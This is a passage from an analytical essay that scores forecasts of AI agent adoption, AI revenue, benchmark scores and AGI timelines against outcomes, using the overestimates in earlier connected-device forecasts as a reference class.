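| IDC: 50% of organisations using agents by 2025 | Late 2024 | 21–40%, depending on country and definition | 1.25 to 2.4 times too high |
| Gartner: up to 40% of business applications with agents by 2026 | August 2025 | No agreed count | Cannot be scored |

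IDC's forecast was about as far off after one year as some device forecasts were after four. Nearly half of the companies in the sample were still evaluating agents or running pilots. Counting them as deployments would be a mistake, even though it could make the forecast look correct, because many pilots in the IoT surveys never led to a full deployment.

IDC surveyed about 1,000 companies each time, and official statistics that include small firms give lower figures for AI of any kind. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of businesses were using AI in some part of their work around the end of 2025. The figure had been about 10% a few months earlier, but much of the rise came from a change in the question, which had previously covered only AI used to produce goods or services.

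In the forecast in the last row, Gartner (2025) expected the share of applications with agents to rise from less than 5% to "up to" 40% within about 16 months. Any result of 40% or less would be consistent with that wording. IDC made a firmer forecast that agents would improve more than 40% of business applications by 2027.

Gibson (2026), in *The five layers AI-first is rewriting*, reports a newer, more ambitious IDC forecast that the share of companies running most of their business processes "AI-first" will rise from 13% in 2026 to 60% by 2029. The 13% starting figure looks high if 29% of companies were using agents in several areas in March, since it is nearly half that share. Without a clear test of what makes a process AI-first, whether the forecast comes true will depend largely on how companies classify their own processes.

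China's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for agents to reach a penetration of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*. IDC expects China to have only 9% of the world's active agents in 2030. If Chinese officials push agents as they pushed connected meters, IDC's forecast for China could be too low, as Ericsson's 2017 forecast of cellular connections was. But a rush to meet the target might also produce many agents that are little used.

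### Cancelled projects

Gartner also made a pessimistic forecast in June 2025, predicting that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. Businesses gave much the same reasons when their IoT projects stalled.

Scoring this forecast of agent project cancellations will require a list of projects and a rule for when one counts as cancelled. Cisco's survey of IoT projects had neither. Agent washing, the relabeling of products such as chatbots as agents, will make scoring harder because a company that drops a relabeled chatbot might report it as a cancelled agent project.

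A high cancellation rate would not by itself refute the forecasts of a billion agents. If 40% of all active agents disappeared, new agents would make up the loss in about seven months at the growth IDC expects. Cancellations would matter more if the companies that cancel do not try again, because that would reduce the growth rate.

### Supply and use

AI makes some things so cheap to produce that the number produced is a poor measure of demand. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days these were more than half of all uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, meaning someone had arranged them to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listeners may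 account for as little as 15% of these streams.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI tracks. Listeners spend much of their time on older music, so new songs by people would also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Still, a forecast of the share of music made by AI would have been right or badly wrong depending on whether it was for uploads or listening.

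The same gap appears in estimates of what agents do. Osmonbekov reports that the research firm PitchBook estimates agents could plausibly do about $20 trillion worth of work and are doing about 1% of it, or $200 billion. The start-up Forsy puts the economic value that agents produce at $36 billion a year. The two firms measure different things, but both figures are small compared with the $20 trillion.

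The $20 trillion figure measures potential, as did Cisco's estimate of how many of the world's objects were still offline. PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang says more of that potential is not being realized because agents cannot easily make payments and nobody has settled who is liable for their mistakes. A more capable model would not remove either problem, because both depend on banks, courts and companies.

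### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed this point into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products and the changes that organisations make around them. Methods can advance very quickly without speeding up adoption or organisational change, which depend on how quickly people learn, companies reorganise and regulators act.

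Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, changed the layout and retrained workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

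The history of connected devices supports forecasts that AI will be deployed slowly, since McKinsey blamed slow adoption for most of the cut in its highest estimate of the IoT's value.

There is a good case against applying that history to AI. A chatbot needs no site visit to install, no battery changes and no 15-year wait for an old device to wear out. A software company can add an agent to a program that millions of people already use, and improve it every few months. Employees can try AI without waiting for their employer to redesign anything. Connecting to older systems was among the hardest parts of an IoT project, and agents can write some of the code for that themselves. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua, and Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion.

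User numbers are the weaker part of this case, because they show only that people have taken the first step, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept can be quick. Revenue is better evidence, since customers soon stop paying for something they never use. But some of Google Cloud's revenue comes from AI developers that rent its computers, and revenue from training a new model does not show that a bank or hospital has adopted AI.

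The two sides disagree most about whether agents will do the reorganising themselves. If a company can hand an agent a whole task, it may not need to rebuild its processes around the technology, and the slow adoption of electricity would be a poor guide to the pace of deployment. But much of that delay would remain if the company has to decide who checks the work, who may approve a payment and who answers for an error.

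### Forecasts of AI revenue

Forecasts of AI spending have been too low, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will repeat the record of connected devices. In October 2023, IDC forecast that spending on generative AI would grow from about $16 billion that year to $143 billion in 2027. At a constant growth rate, spending would have reached about $48 billion in 2025. IDC now puts 2025 spending at $184.3 billion, up 152% from 2024. The forecast ratio for 2025 is about 0.26, and spending passed the level forecast for 2027 two years early.

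OpenAI underestimated its own sales by less. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that the company expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, and its actual revenue was about $13 billion. The forecast, made little more than a year ahead, was 0.9 times the actual figure.

The reverse happened with the IoT, where IDC cut its forecast twice. One possible reason for the difference is that spending on AI can come before its use. IDC's 2023 forecast included servers and other infrastructure, which companies buy because they expect demand. Telecommunications companies also spent heavily on fibre around 2000, and traffic took years to fill it. Heavy spending on servers therefore shows that buyers believed the forecasts, but only later usage can show whether the forecasts were right. IDC may also have widened its definition since 2023, but only a much wider definition would explain a factor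 of nearly four.

### Adjusting the forecast of agents

The device record can be used to adjust IDC's forecasts of agents. The four forecasts that firms made in 2016 for 2020 are the closest to IDC's in time horizon. For IoT devices alone, they were 1.4, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.5 times the later count. Dividing the agent forecasts by these ratios gives the following figures.

| Forecast ratio assumed | 1.3 billion agents in 2028 | 2.2 billion agents in 2030 |
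|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Cisco) | 930 million | 1.6 billion |
| 1.8 (Gartner and IHS Markit) | 720 million | 1.2 billion |
| 2.5 (IDC) | 520 million | 890 million |

IDC's newer model implies about 420 million agents in 2028, so its own revision has already gone further than the largest of these adjustments.

The method is rough partly because the numbers of devices and agents grow at different rates. When the number of devices was growing at about 13% a year, a ratio of 1.8 meant a delay of nearly five years. For agents growing at 130% a year, the same ratio means a delay of about eight months. The record does not show whether to expect the same ratio or the same delay for a new technology.

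A harsher adjustment applies the old error to growth instead of to the final number. In 2016 Gartner expected the number of IoT devices to multiply by 3.25 in four years, but it multiplied by 1.8, a little under half the expected growth on a logarithmic scale. IDC expects the number of agents to multiply by 28 from 2026 to 2030. With the same proportional shortfall, it would multiply by about five, giving about 400 million agents in 2030 instead of 2.2 billion. IDTechEx's radio-tag forecasts, which also assumed very fast growth, are a reason to take this version seriously.

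All of these adjustments also assume that the agent forecasts err in the same direction as the device forecasts. If the reference class had been forecasts of AI spending, the adjustment would have raised the number of agents instead of lowering it. The four ratios also come from one market in one year, so they count as far fewer than four independent cases.

IDC's path leads to about 180 million active agents in 2027, and the harsher path to about 120 million. IDC's next counts should give the first useful check on which path is closer, as long as IDC keeps the same definition of an active agent.

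## What the record implies for forecasts of AI capability

Sanjay Sarma was roughly right in 2001 about when a radio tag would cost five cents, but demand did not surge as he expected. Forecasts of AI capability resemble his price forecast because they concern what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it. The overestimates of connected devices may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of capability forecasts.

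There are still reasons to apply the device record to AI forecasts. AI companies predict powerful systems while raising money to build them, much as Ericsson predicted connected devices while selling networks. Many AI forecasters extend a trend from a few years of data without knowing when it will change. Their most important target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and it is even harder to define than a connected device.

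Anyone can give an AI model a fixed set of problems and count the right answers, so a forecaster is unlikely to start from a figure 2.5 times too high, as Cisco seems to have done with connected devices. Device forecasters went wrong mainly by assuming that people would buy, install and maintain the devices, and a test score doesn't depend on any of those steps. These advantages apply to forecasts of scores on published tests, but much less to forecasts of AGI, for which no agreed test exists.

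### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether the results fell within the range they thought likely.

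The best system then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Systems improved slightly faster than expected at recognising actions in video, but slightly more slowly at resisting images altered to fool them.

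The forecast ratio for MATH is 0.25, but it depends heavily on the deadline. Google published its 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have been nearly double that. The gap between the forecast and actual dates is a steadier measure. The forecasters had expected a score just over 50% in June 2025, so Google's result came about three years early.

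Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

Some forecasters learned quickly from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of June 2023 results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Two questions are little evidence, but benchmark forecasters can at least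 learn from their errors within a year, whereas Ericsson and Cisco had chosen a target date about ten years away.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in these fields and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

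The table, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
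| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were both too low, and the superforecasters' were lower. The four questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because faster progress in language models would push all four results in the same direction. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the full set of questions.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. This is about the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because participants in one tournament underestimated software that developers could test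 at once and overestimated equipment that somebody had to finance and build. But the hydrogen forecast was partly about technical progress, so the contrast may be as much between software and heavy industry as between capability and deployment.

Individual participants' forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the individual ones, but still no better than extending the trend.

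### The expert panel of 2025–2026

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, a project it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts and his own with later results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had been somewhat closer.

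| Quantity | Forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above every group's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
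| AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Even a forecast higher than most of the panel's was about a third of the FrontierMath result, with three months still to go. The researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve the maths problem was 28 years too late. Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

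The row on software tasks uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It expresses the length of tasks a model can complete as the time a skilled person would need for them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes eighteen days after the survey opened, before it had closed.

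Todd made the comparison in October, when a forecast for December 2026 could already have proved too low but not too high, so the comparison will be biased until the year ends. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by December, may turn out to be too high. This bias cannot explain a threefold miss on FrontierMath, but it may make the errors on the list look more one-sided than they are.

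AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. People with a commercial interest erred upwards, as the device record would suggest, but on these measures they were more accurate than most forecasters without such an interest.

### Capability forecasts that ran high

The best-documented overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this estimate to 75%.

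One of these was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The score therefore rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the expected improvement. The forecast ratio is only 1.14, because ratios understate the error when a score starts high and cannot pass 100%.

Much older forecasts of testable abilities missed by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Anyone could test a chess program by playing against it, which made the error easy to see but did not prevent it.

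Forecasts about self-driving cars show both kinds of error. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in one within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline, and only in part of the Phoenix area. By then the cars could drive themselves in places that Waymo had mapped and tested. Deployment took much longer. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, forecast that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In spring 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars and gave some 250,000 paid rides a week.

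Elon Musk's robotaxi forecast failed because the cars could not drive safely without supervision. In April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Buyers and installers were not the obstacle, because most of the robotaxis would be customers' cars, which Tesla would upgrade with new software. When Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car to monitor it.

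Driving is also much harder to test than mathematics. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its car does at least as well. A successful demonstration of a few hundred miles is therefore almost no evidence about the fatal crash rate. Some forecasters treated such demonstrations as proof that the problem was nearly solved, though they showed only how the cars usually drove and not whether failures were rare enough to run a service.

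AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent misses, among them a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Of five settled forecasts, the site had judged only the one about an Olympiad gold medal correct. But it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so that share is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

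### Testing a simple rule

One possible lesson is to discount deployment forecasts but not capability forecasts. The table shows how this rule performs on cases chosen from both sides. "Helps" means following the rule would have given a better forecast than doing the opposite.

| Forecast | Kind | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Capability | Ratio 0.25 | Helps |
| AI wins Olympiad gold | Capability | Earlier than most expected | Helps |
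| SWE-bench score, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Capability | Ratio 1.14 | Fails |
| Computer chess champion | Capability | 29 years late | Fails |
| Tesla cars driving themselves | Capability | At least 5 years late | Fails |
| Connected devices in 2020 | Deployment | Median ratio about 2.1 | Helps |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | Deployment | Ratio 32–60 | Helps |
| Cellular IoT connections, 2023 | Deployment | Ratio about 0.5 | Fails |
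| AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 | Deployment | Ratio 0.53 | Fails |

The last row comes from a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast developments in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they predicted results on five benchmarks well. Their forecast ratios ranged from 0.76 for a cybersecurity test to 1.09 for SWE-bench Verified, with a median of 0.97. Leaving the capability forecasts unadjusted was therefore good advice.

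The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when an up-to-date count for OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have been about $6.4 billion. The starting figure was 0.73 times the up-to-date count, and the forecast growth multiple was 0.72 times the actual one, so each accounts for about half of the miss. Dividing the forecast by 2.1, the median ratio of forecast to outcome for connected devices, would have reduced it to a quarter of the actual figure.

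Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment, since a few heavy users can raise it without AI spreading widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect but more useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except possibly on revenue. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

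The rule fails because it sorts forecasts by subject instead of by what could delay them. A programmer can start paying for a coding assistant in minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, after usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. A carbon-capture plant, by contrast, needs financing, land and years of construction. Similarly, a benchmark score requires a model to get most of the answers right once, while a driverless taxi has to avoid rare, serious mistakes over millions of trips. A more useful version would discount any forecast, of either kind, that depends on many further steps or on very high reliability.

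Even this version relies on a narrow record. Nearly all the recent capability forecasts that were too low concern language models between 2022 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast. If progress slowed, forecasters who had learned from those misses could easily overcorrect.

### Where the forecasts stand now

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, although they do not all describe the same event.

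| Forecaster, 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Median of 2040 for full automation |
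| Superforecasters on the panel, April–May | AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel, April–May | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project changed its view mainly because of one measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

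In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure matches applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4%. If the effect is real, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that two of the same authors had judged too fast in February.

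The estimate is a rough measurement. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only 1.3. METR also wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, just as they could not check the operators' data behind Cisco's traffic forecasts.

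Any forecast beyond the measured pace is extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace the best researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method extends a trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do, and another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several depend on recent data from Anthropic.

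Forecast dates also depend on the choice of threshold. The group's earlier forecasts were for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to this milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had already lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one because a new model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumed, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half in all, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his revised view of what the milestone requires.

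Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas he had previously expected it to take at least most of a decade. He cites METR's estimate, AI's recent results in mathematics, and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The mathematics results are measured, but Patel extends them to AI research by analogy. He defends the analogy by arguing that a laboratory needs training methods that work and doesn't need deep new theory.

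The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. Another difficulty is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may mean training one. Patel still agrees with sceptics about ordinary work, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity.

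Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether a feedback loop, in which better AI keeps improving AI research, could compress years of progress into months with a fixed supply of computing power. In their conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence insufficient, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. METR's estimate suggests that AI has begun to speed up research, but it cannot show how long the effect would continue to grow without more computers.

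The panel's dates are judgements, and its definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most panellists must also agree that it exists. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Without that assumption, their answers imply a median of about 2057.

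The panel gave these answers before METR's estimate and the autumn's mathematics results, and it had underestimated the benchmarks. That is a reason to expect earlier dates in its next survey on the question, but it gives little indication of how much earlier. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of risks by 2100.
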